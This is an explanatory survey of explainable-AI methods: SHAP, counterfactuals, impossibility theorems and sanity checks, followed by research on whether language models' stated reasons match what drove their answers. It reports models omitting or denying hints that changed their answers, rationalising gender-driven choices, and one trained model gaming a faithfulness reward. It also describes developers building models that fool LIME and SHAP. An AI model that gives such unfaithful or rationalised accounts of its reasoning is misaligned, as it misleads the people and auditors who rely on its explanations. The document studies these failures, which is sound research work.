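SHAP software usually averages over many baselines, such as the bank's past applicants. If half of them had neither problem, 30 per cent had only a low income, 10 per cent had only a default and 10 per cent had both, the averages are 0.35 for low income and 0.55 for the default. They add up to 0.9, which is the applicant's output of 1 minus the average output of 0.1.

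| Baseline | Low income | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Neither problem | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Low income only | 0 | 1 |
| Default only | 1 | 0 |
| Average of past applicants | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The arithmetic is right in every row, but each row suits a different question. The first suits someone who wants to know how she differs from an applicant with no problems. The second suits an applicant who asks why the bank refused her when her neighbour, who earns the same, got a loan. Whoever sets the baseline chooses between these questions, often without realising it, and seldom has a neutral option. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) warns that tables of data rarely contain a natural reference point, and that moving the baseline from zero to the mean or the median can fundamentally change the attributions. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) finds a single baseline the easiest to understand but raises the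 question of where to set it.

The proof that Shapley values are unique applies only after someone has decided what it means for an input to be absent, so it does not help with that choice. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several versions of Shapley values and found they gave very different results. One version replaces the baseline with the average output for people in the data who share the applicant's known values. If most people in her postcode have low incomes and defaults, this version can attribute part of the decision to the postcode even though the rule never uses it.

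Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen in a diabetes model they trained on data from 442 patients. The model ignored seven of its ten inputs, but this version of SHAP gave all seven a share. The baseline version correctly gave them zero. An auditor who used the wrong version to check that a model ignores race could raise a false alarm.

### Counterfactuals: searching for a change

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017). For an application *x*, the explanation should name the smallest change *v* for which the model decides differently on *x* + *v*.

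Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that practical algorithms don't solve exactly for the smallest change that would flip the decision. They search near the application, for example by moving in the direction that changes the output fastest, and stop at a point where the decision flips. The change they find would have flipped the decision, but a smaller one might have too.

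The refused applicant has two counterfactuals, because either a higher income or no default would have been enough. Which change is smaller depends on how many pounds of income equal one default, and someone also has to decide that. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals and considering what each person can change.

The smallest change may also be unrealistic. An image classifier can give a different label when pixels are changed too slightly for a person to notice, apparently because the altered picture is no longer quite like any real photograph. Wachter and colleagues therefore say the altered case must be *possible* as well as close. For instance, a higher income may be possible only with a change of job.

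A single counterfactual can prove that an input mattered to a decision, but not that it didn't. If the smallest change that reverses a refusal includes the applicant's race, the decision depended on race. If that change doesn't include race, race may still have mattered, because a counterfactual describes only one of the ways to reach a different decision.

The simple loan rule therefore has at least three correct explanations: the two problems were equally responsible, the default was wholly responsible, and fixing either problem would have been enough. In practice, the bank or its software supplier chooses which one the applicant hears.

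With real models the choice is harder, because nobody can read the rule to see which explanations are true. Günther and colleagues cite studies, including Krishna and colleagues (2022), which found that different methods tend to give widely different results for the same model. Krishna and colleagues named this the disagreement problem. Two methods may disagree because they answer different questions or because one is wrong, and nobody can tell which from their outputs alone.

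### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the applicant can't safely infer from SHAP that earning a little more would help, even if SHAP attributes a good deal of her refusal to income.

Their theorems cover attribution methods that are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method's attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for the baseline. When the model is a sum of separate effects, one for each input, a linear method computes each input's attribution from that input's effect alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each input along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

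The theorems also need two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary around the case and the baseline includes values further away. The second is that the model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour near the case with a simple pattern of straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet the second condition.

Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the applicant and any number, some model in the family behaves that way near her and gives the input that number as its attribution. This is easiest to see when income is the only input, because completeness then forces its attribution to equal the output minus the average output. If the applicant's risk score is 0.8 and the average is 0.5, income gets 0.3 whether a small pay rise would lower her score or raise it. The calculation uses the average over other people and doesn't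 take into account how the score changes near her income.

Bilodeau and colleagues then consider someone who uses the attribution to decide which of two behaviours the model has, such as a score that rises with income or one that falls. The *specificity* is the guaranteed chance of a correct answer if the model has the first behaviour, and the *sensitivity* is the guaranteed chance if it has the second. However the person reads the attribution, the two add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves.

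This result concerns guarantees across a whole family of models, so attributions might be more reliable for a particular bank's model. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore ran experiments on five tables of data, one of them about credit approval, and three sets of images. They trained ten neural networks on each. Then they varied one input at a time by up to a tenth of its range to see which direction raised the output, and checked whether the attributions predicted this. They also tested whether attributions could identify the inputs the output was sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance on almost every test. LIME and methods based on the gradient, which is the slope of the model's output at the case being explained, did much better on some of the tables. On images, every method was about as good as guessing.

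SHAP's arithmetic is still correct. It divides up the difference between the applicant and the baseline, which is a legitimate thing to want to know. But the theorems show that, without further knowledge of the model, we can't use that division to predict what would happen if she earned more.

To find that out, the bank can run the model with a higher income. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend such direct tests and calculate how many are needed. Suppose the output changes by at most *L* times the change in the input, and the bank wants to detect an effect of at least *ε* when the input moves by up to *δ*. Then *n* random tests detect it with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − 2*ε*/*Lδ*)ⁿ. With *L* = 1, *ε* = 0.01 and *δ* = 0.05, five tests of one input give a 92 per cent chance. The number of tests needed for the same chance grows exponentially with the number of inputs varied together, and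 is roughly 20,000 for ten inputs.

Running a model that many times takes little computation for a small credit model but a lot for a large language model. *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (Teofili, Firmani and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that match database records. It found that post-hoc methods were considerably more trustworthy than the models' self-explanations but required too much computation to be practical.

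### Newer proofs and proposed repairs

A better method may not remove the difficulty. Günther and colleagues argue that the flaw is trying to explain arbitrarily complicated models one case at a time. They imagine someone who knows what kind of model the bank uses and what it decided about one applicant. Many possible models fit these facts. They call an explanation *informative* if the models that also fit the explanation form a less complex set, and they measure a set's complexity by how well its models can fit random labels.

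Their proofs show that the same method can be informative or not, depending on what people already know about the model:

| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Any function with a slope at every point | One whose slope is limited and changes gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A decision tree of limited depth |
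| Counterfactual | Any function with a slope at every point | One whose output can change only at a limited rate |

The proof for SHAP uses the fact that an applicant's SHAP values depend only on the average output and on the outputs for cases that share at least one feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can produce the required outputs for those cases and almost any outputs for all other cases.

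Günther and colleagues suggest two ways to fix this. The developer can disclose something about the model, such as a limit on how fast its output changes, or can state that the explanation holds throughout a region around the case. To do the second, the bank might tell the applicant that the importance of her default would be about the same for anyone with an income within £2,000 of hers.

Their standard matters more to an auditor than to an applicant. "Without the default, we would have approved the loan" can fail the test because it hardly narrows down the possible models. But it may be the one fact the applicant wanted, and the bank can verify it by running the model once more. The result does show how little someone learns about a complex model as a whole from an explanation of one decision.

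*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reports that ordinary attribution also fails for very simple functions with a single group of correlated inputs, and proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. For the loan rule, a group score could show that the income and the default caused the refusal together, which separate scores of one half each don't convey.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Suppose the bank trains its model twice, and income and savings rise and fall together in its records. One version may rely mostly on income and the other mostly on savings, even though both predict equally well. A faithful ranking would then differ between the two versions, so a stable ranking has to misdescribe one of them or leave the two inputs unranked. The paper proposes combining attributions from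 many models. This shows more stably which inputs matter in general, but it may not describe the one model that refused the applicant.

### Sanity checks and deliberate deception

Researchers can also test an explanation method by breaking the model and checking whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced the numbers a network had learned in training with random ones, which destroyed its ability to classify. The maps from some widely used methods barely changed, so those maps could not have shown what the network had learned.

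This check can rule out a bad explanation but does little to confirm a good one. Günther and colleagues describe an "explanation" that only repeats the output. It would pass because it changes whenever the output does, yet it tells the reader nothing new.

These tests assume that the developer is honest. Slack and colleagues (2020) showed that a dishonest developer can build a model that fools LIME and SHAP. Both methods query the model with artificial cases, many of which don't resemble real applications. The developer can build the model to detect these cases and apply a harmless rule to them, while deciding real applications by race. The explanation then mentions only harmless inputs. One of Günther and colleagues' proofs uses the same weakness, since changing a model's outputs on cases that never occur can change its SHAP values without altering any real decision.

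Zhou and Joachims (2023) show in *How to Explain and Justify Almost Any Decision* that a dishonest decision-maker may not even need a special model, because choosing the explanation can be enough. They took the records of 6,172 people whom a Florida county had assessed with COMPAS, a tool for predicting rearrest. They used 4,937 records to look for statistical statements that could defend a decision, and the other 1,235 as decisions to defend. Each statement mentioned at most two or three facts, such as the charge and the number of earlier convictions, and said that people with those facts were significantly more or less likely to reoffend than everyone else. Anyone could check these statements against the public records.

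For 68 per cent of the test cases, Zhou and Joachims found one statement that supported "high risk" and another that supported "low risk". They also built a model that ranked people by race alone, and could defend 88 per cent of its decisions without mentioning race, compared with 91 per cent of the original COMPAS decisions. The method is to test many combinations of facts and report only a convenient one. Zhou and Joachims call these statements justifications, but they become rationalisations if the decision-maker presents them as the cause of the decision.

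Comparing many cases makes the deception easier to notice, but still not easy to prove. For each decision they defended, Zhou and Joachims measured what share of the people who fit the explanation had received the same decision. The share averaged 67 per cent for the original decisions and 62 per cent for the racist model. A short explanation has exceptions even when it is honest, so no obvious threshold separates honest explanations from deceptive ones.

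The racist model stood out more clearly when the researchers allowed statements to mention race. Its figure rose from 62 to 92 per cent, while the figure for the original decisions rose only from 67 to 69. This comparison requires a record of the cases and decisions but no explanation from the decision-maker. Zhou and Joachims conclude that outside auditors should have access to such records, because a right to an explanation will not by itself expose a discriminatory system.

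### Looking for faults

Defenders of attribution methods can reply that these results concern demanding uses, and that an engineer looking for a fault needs much less. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted messages from online discussion groups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It classified 94 per cent of the held-out test messages correctly. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism group. The classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to this dataset and would have failed on messages from elsewhere.

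The explanation was useful here because the engineers could confirm it without trusting LIME, by counting the words in the data. If an attribution points to the wrong input, an engineer loses an afternoon, but an applicant may spend a year trying to change something that doesn't affect the decision.

This defence supports investigating a suspicious attribution, but a harmless-looking one is not evidence that the model is sound. Someone checking whether a model relies on an irrelevant or forbidden input needs to know whether its output is sensitive to that input. When Bilodeau and colleagues tested whether SHAP could detect such sensitivity, it did little better than chance.

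### Reading the model instead

Rudin's alternative avoids the problem, because a model that people can read is its own explanation. The usual objection is that readable models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee, for example, wrote in 2017 that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets.

How much accuracy a readable model loses seems to depend on the data. Rudin argues that there is often no significant difference when the inputs are already meaningful quantities in a table, such as incomes and past convictions, and her three-rule rival to COMPAS is an example. Experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues fit this view. Gradients worked better on tables than on images, and the researchers suspect this was because the networks had learned fairly simple patterns from the tables. If so, a readable model might have learned them too. A readable model may still be less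 accurate in lending, but a bank can measure the difference by training both kinds of model on its own records and comparing their errors.

It is much less certain how much performance an interpretable model loses on language and images, since a short list of rules can't process a page of text or a photograph. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues for building interpretability into language models during training. Ordinary training rewards only good predictions, so nothing ensures that the concepts a post-hoc method finds are the ones the model uses to make its predictions. The paper also warns that even a faithful post-hoc explanation can be arbitrary, because many different models may fit the same data equally well.

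A readable model doesn't remove that last problem. The bank might have had another, equally accurate rule that would have approved the applicant, and reading the rule that refused her won't tell her why the bank chose that one. Making the model readable also doesn't reduce the number of correct explanations, as the loan rule shows. But if she can read the rule, she can work out whichever explanation she needs instead of relying on the one the bank picked.

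## Experiments on whether a language model's stated reasons match what drove its answer

Nobody can read a large language model the way the applicant can read a two-part loan rule, but anyone can ask one for its reasons and get them in plain English. Suppose a loan officer pastes an application into a chatbot, which recommends approval. She pastes it in again with one extra sentence, "My manager thinks we should refuse this one", and the chatbot now recommends refusal, giving the applicant's low income as the reason. The income is the same in both versions, so unless the recommendation changed by chance between runs, the extra sentence changed it, and the explanation doesn't mention that sentence.

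Researchers use a standard experiment, the *intervention test*, to compare a model's stated reasons with what drove its answer. They run the model on an input, change one thing and run it again. Then they check whether the answer changed and whether the new explanation mentions what they changed.

Pepa Atanasova and colleagues (2023) introduced a version of the test that inserts a single word. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give two examples from Qwen2.5-72B, a large model that anyone can download. The model had to decide whether a description supports a statement, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one example, the description said that a teacher was telling students to be quiet in a museum, and the statement said that she wanted the class to enjoy a field trip. The model answered that the description left the statement open. When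 the researchers changed "enjoy" to "exultantly enjoy", the model switched to "contradicts", and its explanation cited the new word.

In the other description, an older man swept the ground while someone else entered a building, and the statement was that the older man was outdoors. The model gave "leaves it open" a probability of 99.8 per cent. When the researchers described the building as "greyish", the model gave "supports" a probability of 93.8 per cent and explained that a man sweeping the ground must be outdoors, although he was also sweeping the ground in the original description.

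A failure like this is good evidence that the explanation left out something that mattered. As Atanasova and colleagues pointed out, passing the test doesn't establish that an explanation is faithful. The researchers have checked only one word, and the explanation may omit other causes.

### Hints that change the answer

Random words seldom change a model's answer, so many researchers insert more persuasive text. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) began this line of work. They added text that favoured a particular answer, for example by attributing that answer to an authority figure. The models' answers shifted towards the suggested one, but their step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the suggestion.

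Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long trace before every answer, and Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two of them by putting six kinds of hint into multiple-choice questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent. The traces that omitted the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so length does not show that a trace is complete. Chen and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well, in a setting where it made the models rely on hints more often, but the share of traces that mentioned the hints stayed below 2 per cent.

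In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025), James Chua and Owain Evans compared reasoning models with seven models that had no reasoning training. The ordinary models rarely mentioned a cue that had swayed their answer. The reasoning models did so more often, although the rate varied greatly from one cue to another. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes earlier findings in which reasoning models falsely wrote that they saw no hint in a question while giving the answer the hint suggested.

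Young repeated Chen and colleagues' experiment on 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights, the latest from early 2026. The models answered 498 questions, some on general academic subjects and some on science at graduate level. Over 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times. The trace acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of these cases for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, the lowest rate, and 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the highest. The low rates found in 2025 therefore don't hold for every reasoning model. A model's training method predicted its rate better than its size did.

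How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on its type. They acknowledged 35.5 per cent of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 per cent of hints that invited them to agree with the user. The loan officer's remark about her manager resembles the second type. In another experiment that Young reports, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones.

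Such percentages depend on where researchers look and how they count. A keyword search found that models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. Young takes this to suggest that the models recognise the hint and suppress it. But the final answers may leave it out because they are short and the prompt didn't ask about hints. Either way, someone who reads only the final answer will usually miss the cause. Young also found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

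*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) moved the hint into the reasoning trace. The researchers inserted thoughts such as "I should avoid Lincoln" as though the model had written them, and the models' outputs usually followed them. DeepSeek-R1 disclosed the inserted thought 35.3 per cent of the time when it was plausible and 5.1 per cent when it was extreme. The rates for the small model Qwen3-8B were 14.2 and 1.0 per cent.

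This experiment helps separate two kinds of faithfulness. Siegel and colleagues call a trace *causally* faithful if the answer depends on it, and an explanation *explanatorily* faithful if it describes what drove the answer. The traces had a causal role, because the inserted thoughts drove the outputs, but the models' later explanations mostly left those thoughts out. Tamera Lanham and colleagues (2023) tested how much answers depend on traces by cutting the traces short or adding mistakes to them, and found that it varied a good deal between tasks.

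#### Whether an omitted hint is always a fault

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible in some cases. For example, a remark that a professor favours B might lead a model to look harder for arguments for B and find a sound one that settles the question. Its trace would then include the argument that led to the answer but omit the remark that prompted the search.

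How much an omitted influence matters depends on what the reader needs. A student who wants to know why B is correct can check the argument itself. But a loan officer who wants to know whether the chatbot assessed the applicant or deferred to her manager can't learn that from an explanation that leaves the manager out.

Hint tests also become less useful as models improve, because they follow fewer hints and leave researchers fewer cases to examine. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* calls this the "vanishing signal problem" and quotes Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it had no workable test dedicated to the faithfulness of reasoning. A model that ignores hints may still give inaccurate accounts of how other information affected its answers.

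### Comparing influence with mentions

If explanations are scored by how often they mention influential edits, a model could get a perfect score by repeating the whole input in every explanation, as Noah Siegel and three colleagues pointed out in *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024). Readers would then learn nothing about which parts of the input mattered.

Their remedy was to look at harmless edits too, and to ask whether explanations mention influential edits more often than harmless ones. Suppose researchers make 100 edits with these results:

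| | Explanation mentions the edit | Explanation omits it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changed | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Answer stayed the same | 20 | 60 | 80 |
| Total | 35 | 65 | 100 |

The correlation between influence and mention, which statisticians call the phi coefficient, is

φ = (15 × 60 − 5 × 20) / √(20 × 80 × 35 × 65) ≈ 800 / 1,908 ≈ 0.42

The four numbers under the root are the row and column totals. A score of 1 means that the explanations mentioned every influential edit and no others, and 0 means that whether they mentioned an edit was unrelated to whether it was influential.

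If the explanations mentioned all 100 edits, the top row would be 20 and 0 and the second row 80 and 0. The numerator would be 20 × 0 − 0 × 80 = 0. The denominator would also be 0, because something that never varies cannot correlate with anything, and researchers count this as a score of zero. Mentioning half the edits at random would give 10 and 10 in the top row and 40 and 40 in the second, which also scores zero. Siegel and colleagues prove that explanations whose mentions are unrelated to influence have an expected score no higher than zero.

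Other ways of scoring the same 100 edits give much higher results. The explanations mention 15 of the 20 edits that changed the answer, or 75 per cent. Another version of the test counts an edit as a failure only if it changed the answer and the explanation did not mention it. Five of the 100 edits fail, so the score is 95 per cent. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) warns that this version approaches a perfect score whenever edits rarely change answers, whatever the explanations contain.

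*The Probabilities Also Matter* originally measured influence by how far an edit shifted the model's probabilities, so a shift from 60 to 90 per cent would count even if the answer stayed the same. Because developers often keep these probabilities private, Siegel and colleagues introduced the simpler yes-or-no version in 2025 and found that it predicted 92 per cent of the variation in the original score.

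The correlation has its own weakness, since it depends on the choice of edits. In the example, the explanations mention 75 per cent of influential edits and 25 per cent of harmless ones, giving a correlation of 0.42. At the same rates of mention, the correlation would be 0.50 if half of all edits changed the answer, and 0.24 if only 5 per cent did. Correlations from different sets of edits therefore aren't directly comparable.

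Siegel and colleagues propose a measure that avoids this. They ask the model for explanations at several levels of detail, then plot the share of influential edits they mention against the share of harmless edits they mention. The area under the line is 0.5 for explanations no better than chance and 1 for perfect ones. In the example, which has only one level of detail, the area would be 0.75 however many edits changed the answer.

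The study tested 75 models with up to 72 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Larger and more capable models did better on every measure. This is encouraging, but the tasks were short classification problems, and the influence tested, an odd adverb, is not the kind that would concern a bank.

### Editing what people care about

In *Walk the Talk?*, Katie Matton and colleagues (2025) changed whole concepts in a question, such as a patient's age, instead of single words. A language model identified the concepts, and the researchers altered one at a time. This is closer to what a refused applicant would want to test. According to *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Matton and colleagues found that models were less faithful on ethical questions and that larger models didn't do better, contrary to Siegel and colleagues' results. Nobody has settled whether the results differ because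 of the edits, the models or the scoring.

Siegel and colleagues describe experiments in which eight leading models assessed applicants for jobs, loans and university places. Comparing pairs of applications that differed in one respect revealed biases that the models' explanations didn't mention. Some concerned gender, race or religion, which an auditor would look for, but others concerned less expected factors, such as fluency in Spanish or the formality of the writing. For example, a loan applicant refused partly because her letter was informal would get an explanation about her finances.

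Concept edits can produce impossible cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied Matton and colleagues' method to records of breast cancer patients, and some of the altered records were medically inconsistent. A model's response to such records may be poor evidence of how it responds to real ones.

### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

Researchers can also ask the model to suggest an edit instead of choosing one themselves. The refused applicant could likewise ask the chatbot what would have to change for it to recommend approval. This kind of self-explanation is useful in practice because she can check it by making the change and asking again.

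Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, ran this check on ten models, from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. Each model first judged either whether a film review was favourable or whether one sentence followed from another. The researchers then asked it to make the smallest edit to the text that would change its answer, gave it the edited text, and recorded whether the answer changed.

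Each doubling in model size was associated with a rise of about 12 percentage points in the success rate, after controlling for the task, model family and prompt. Most edits were small. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that human annotators had marked as evidence for the answer.

In one condition, Kalyvas and colleagues told the models to name the key evidence behind their answer before editing that evidence. This made the explanations more plausible, because the edits were smaller and closer to the human annotations, but less faithful, because the edits changed the models' answers less often.

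A successful edit is still weak evidence of what drove the original decision. Changing "dreadful" to "wonderful" in a film review will change the verdict of almost any competent classifier, including one the editor has never seen. The larger models may therefore have succeeded because they understood film reviews better, without being any better at explaining their own decisions. Harry Mayne and colleagues (2025) had earlier described self-generated counterfactuals as unreliable in the subtitle of their paper *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*.

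#### Self-explanations against computed ones

Teofili and colleagues compared self-explanations with post-hoc methods, and their results favoured the post-hoc methods. They used three language models to decide whether pairs of database records matched. One record might list a Nikon D850 camera and the other a Nikon D750. The models scored the importance of each word or field and proposed a change that would reverse the decision. For example, changing "D850" to "D750" might turn a non-match into a match.

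On ten datasets, the models' self-explanations were unstable and only weakly faithful, and they often conflicted with the counterfactual evidence. Rewording the request could change the explanations. When Teofili and colleagues asked the models how they had reached their scores, different models described different and largely inconsistent procedures.

The post-hoc methods had an advantage in this comparison. One of them, MINUN, keeps editing a pair of records until the decision changes, so its counterfactuals are almost guaranteed to pass a test of whether the decision changes. The comparison is still fair for someone who needs a counterfactual that works, but it is weaker evidence of which account better describes the model's reasoning as a whole.

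Teofili and colleagues built ELLMER to make such searches practical by starting from the features that the self-explanations name. Its results were nearly as good as those of the post-hoc methods and took as little as a tenth of the computation. Even unreliable self-explanations can therefore help by suggesting where to look, as long as another method checks them.

### Training models to mention what influenced them

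Measures of faithfulness can also serve as training rewards. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) tried this with two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*. They edited prompts by adding either random words or suggestions such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". Half the edits in their data changed the model's answer and half didn't, so a model could not do well by always or never mentioning them.

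The researchers first trained the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an edit had changed their decision. The correlation between Qwen's predictions about random words and the true effects rose from 0.24 to 0.55. But the models' ordinary explanations still did not mention the influences, and some stated that the word had no effect.

Cheah and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on the explanations themselves. An explanation earned a reward if it mentioned an edit that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't. This worked well on the kinds of task used in training. How well it carried over to new tasks depended on the edit, as the correlations between influence and mention show:

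| Edits and tasks | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions, familiar tasks | 0.04 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Suggestions, new tasks | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| Random words, familiar tasks | 0.05 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Random words, new tasks | −0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

The models learned to report suggestions on tasks they had not trained on, and Qwen did this much better than Llama. They learned almost no general ability to report random words. Training on one kind of edit also did little to improve reporting of the other. Cheah and colleagues report one exception, a correlation of 0.18 for Llama, but their text and results table are inconsistent about whether it came from training on suggestions or on random words.

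Suggestions may transfer better because they resemble one another. A model can learn to look for phrases such as "my teacher believes" in any question, but any adverb might be the influential one. If so, training has taught the models to report a familiar type of influence. That is useful to a bank that knows which influences to worry about, but it would not reveal an unexpected one, such as the formality of an applicant's letter.

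Two further problems make the gains uncertain. The researchers labelled which edits were influential before training and never updated the labels, although training may have changed the models' decisions. They acknowledge that part of the improvement could come from decisions shifting towards the old labels. The reward also required only that the explanation mention the inserted word. In one question, a character called Remy is in a hurry to give directions, and the researchers inserted "tutorially" into one of the possible answers. After training, Llama's explanation earned the reward by remarking that Remy would not worry about organising the directions "in a tutorially fashion", without saying that the word had changed the answer.

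### Predicting what the model will do next

A more demanding test is whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's other decisions. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Harry Mayne, Justin Singh Kang and colleagues had 18 models answer yes-or-no questions and explain their answers. For example, a model might decide whether a patient has heart disease based on his age, symptoms and test results.

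The researchers then found a second patient in the same data who differed from the first in at most two respects. Another model, the *predictor*, received descriptions of both patients and the first model's answer about the first, and predicted what that model would say about the second. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Five models served as predictors.

The measure is *normalised simulatability gain*, the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

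gain = (accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it) / (1 − accuracy without it)

If accuracy rises from 0.70 to 0.79, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 0.30, which means the explanation removed 30 per cent of the errors. A negative gain means predictors did worse with the explanation than without it.

Dividing by the room for improvement makes it easier to compare models that differ in how predictable they are to begin with. The subtraction matters even more, because a predictor can often guess without the explanation that a model will give two similar patients the same diagnosis, and the explanation should not be credited for that.

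Mayne, Kang and colleagues used 7,000 pairs of cases from seven datasets, on subjects such as diabetes, income and whether an employee will leave a company. Explanations improved prediction for all 18 models, with gains of 11 to 37 per cent. The gain rose steadily with model size in the Qwen family but showed no clear trend among the commercial models. For the Qwen models, the explanation given with the answer helped predictors more than the reasoning trace did, perhaps because the trace was over five times as long.

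#### What the gain consists of

Sensible remarks about heart disease might help a predictor regardless of which model wrote them. Mayne, Kang and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The researchers see this as evidence of privileged self-knowledge, a claim that studies of model internals can test more directly.

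For the GPT-5 models, self-explanations gave a gain of 35.9 per cent, compared with 31.7 per cent for explanations from outside models. Across the families, outside models' explanations gave roughly nine-tenths of the benefit, even though those models had no access to the process that produced the answer. Most of the predictive value of these explanations seems to come from general reasoning about the case, which many capable models share.

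Some of the gain may also come from correcting the predictors' tendency to expect too many changes. Without an explanation, they wrongly expected the answer to change in 17 to 39 per cent of the cases where it stayed the same. Explanations cut these errors by about a third to a half. They might do this by revealing what the model relied on, or merely by making its first answer seem unlikely to change.

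#### When explanations mislead

After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong on 5 to 15 per cent of the pairs, depending on the model. Mayne, Kang and colleagues call these explanations highly misleading. The smallest models had the highest rates, but the rate was still 7.7 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 6.4 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5. Some predictors may have been wrong without the explanation too, so it didn't necessarily cause every error.

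The clearest example comes from a set of driving dilemmas. In one, a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders. Going straight on would again have followed the stated principle, but GPT-5.2 chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same pair of cases.

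The explanation was at least partly a rationalisation, because gender changed the decision and the explanation left it out. The principle sounds respectable, so a reader who saw only the first case would have no reason to doubt it.

Explanations also helped least on such dilemmas, where the average gain was 6 per cent, compared with 43 per cent on diabetes. For Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model, the gain on the dilemmas was −30 per cent, meaning its explanations did more harm than good. On the income data, however, the researchers found no sign that explanations were especially misleading about race, sex or age. The problems there involved education and occupation, which suggests that the explanations described a complicated judgement poorly rather than concealed a prejudice.

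### What each test can miss

An explanation can predict behaviour well and still omit a cause. Suppose a chatbot recommends refusing loans mainly because of income and past defaults, but an unfavourable postcode also decides a few borderline cases. Its explanations mention only income and defaults. If the postcode matters in 5 of 100 test cases and a predictor who reads the explanations gets the other 95 right, accuracy might rise from 0.70 without the explanations to 0.95 with them. That would be 0.83 of the maximum possible gain, far above anything in the experiment, but applicants whose postcode had counted against them would still receive a false explanation.

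A faithful explanation can also fail to help with prediction. Mayne, Kang and colleagues repeat an example in which a model answers that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea and explains that it compared their weights. To predict whether the model will answer that a pea weighs as much as a dollar bill, an observer would have to know the weight the model assigns to a dollar bill. Mayne, Kang and colleagues therefore kept the case to be predicted close to the case explained.

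| Test | What a good result means | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Hints | The trace or answer mentions suggestions that changed the answer | Causes that were in the question from the start |
| Influence and mention | Explanations mention influential edits more than harmless ones | Whether the explanation gives the edit its true role |
| Self-written counterfactuals | The proposed change does reverse the answer | Whether the same feature produced the original answer |
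| Prediction | The explanation helps an observer anticipate similar decisions | Causes that rarely matter in the chosen cases |

Unsurprisingly, then, the tests give conflicting results even on basic questions such as whether larger models explain themselves better. An applicant who wants to reapply mostly needs to know whether a proposed change works. An auditor who suspects a particular bias can test for it by editing that feature and doesn't need the average scores.

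The prediction study also covers only some uses of language models. All its main tasks had two possible answers, and all seven datasets were tables that the researchers had turned into short descriptions. They say extending the measure to free text is an open problem. Their observers were language models too, and the two strongest gained only about 5 percentage points in accuracy from the explanations, compared with 11 or 12 for the others. A loan officer might gain more or less, and she might respond to a persuasive explanation in ways a predictor wouldn't.

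### Whether edits suit language models at all

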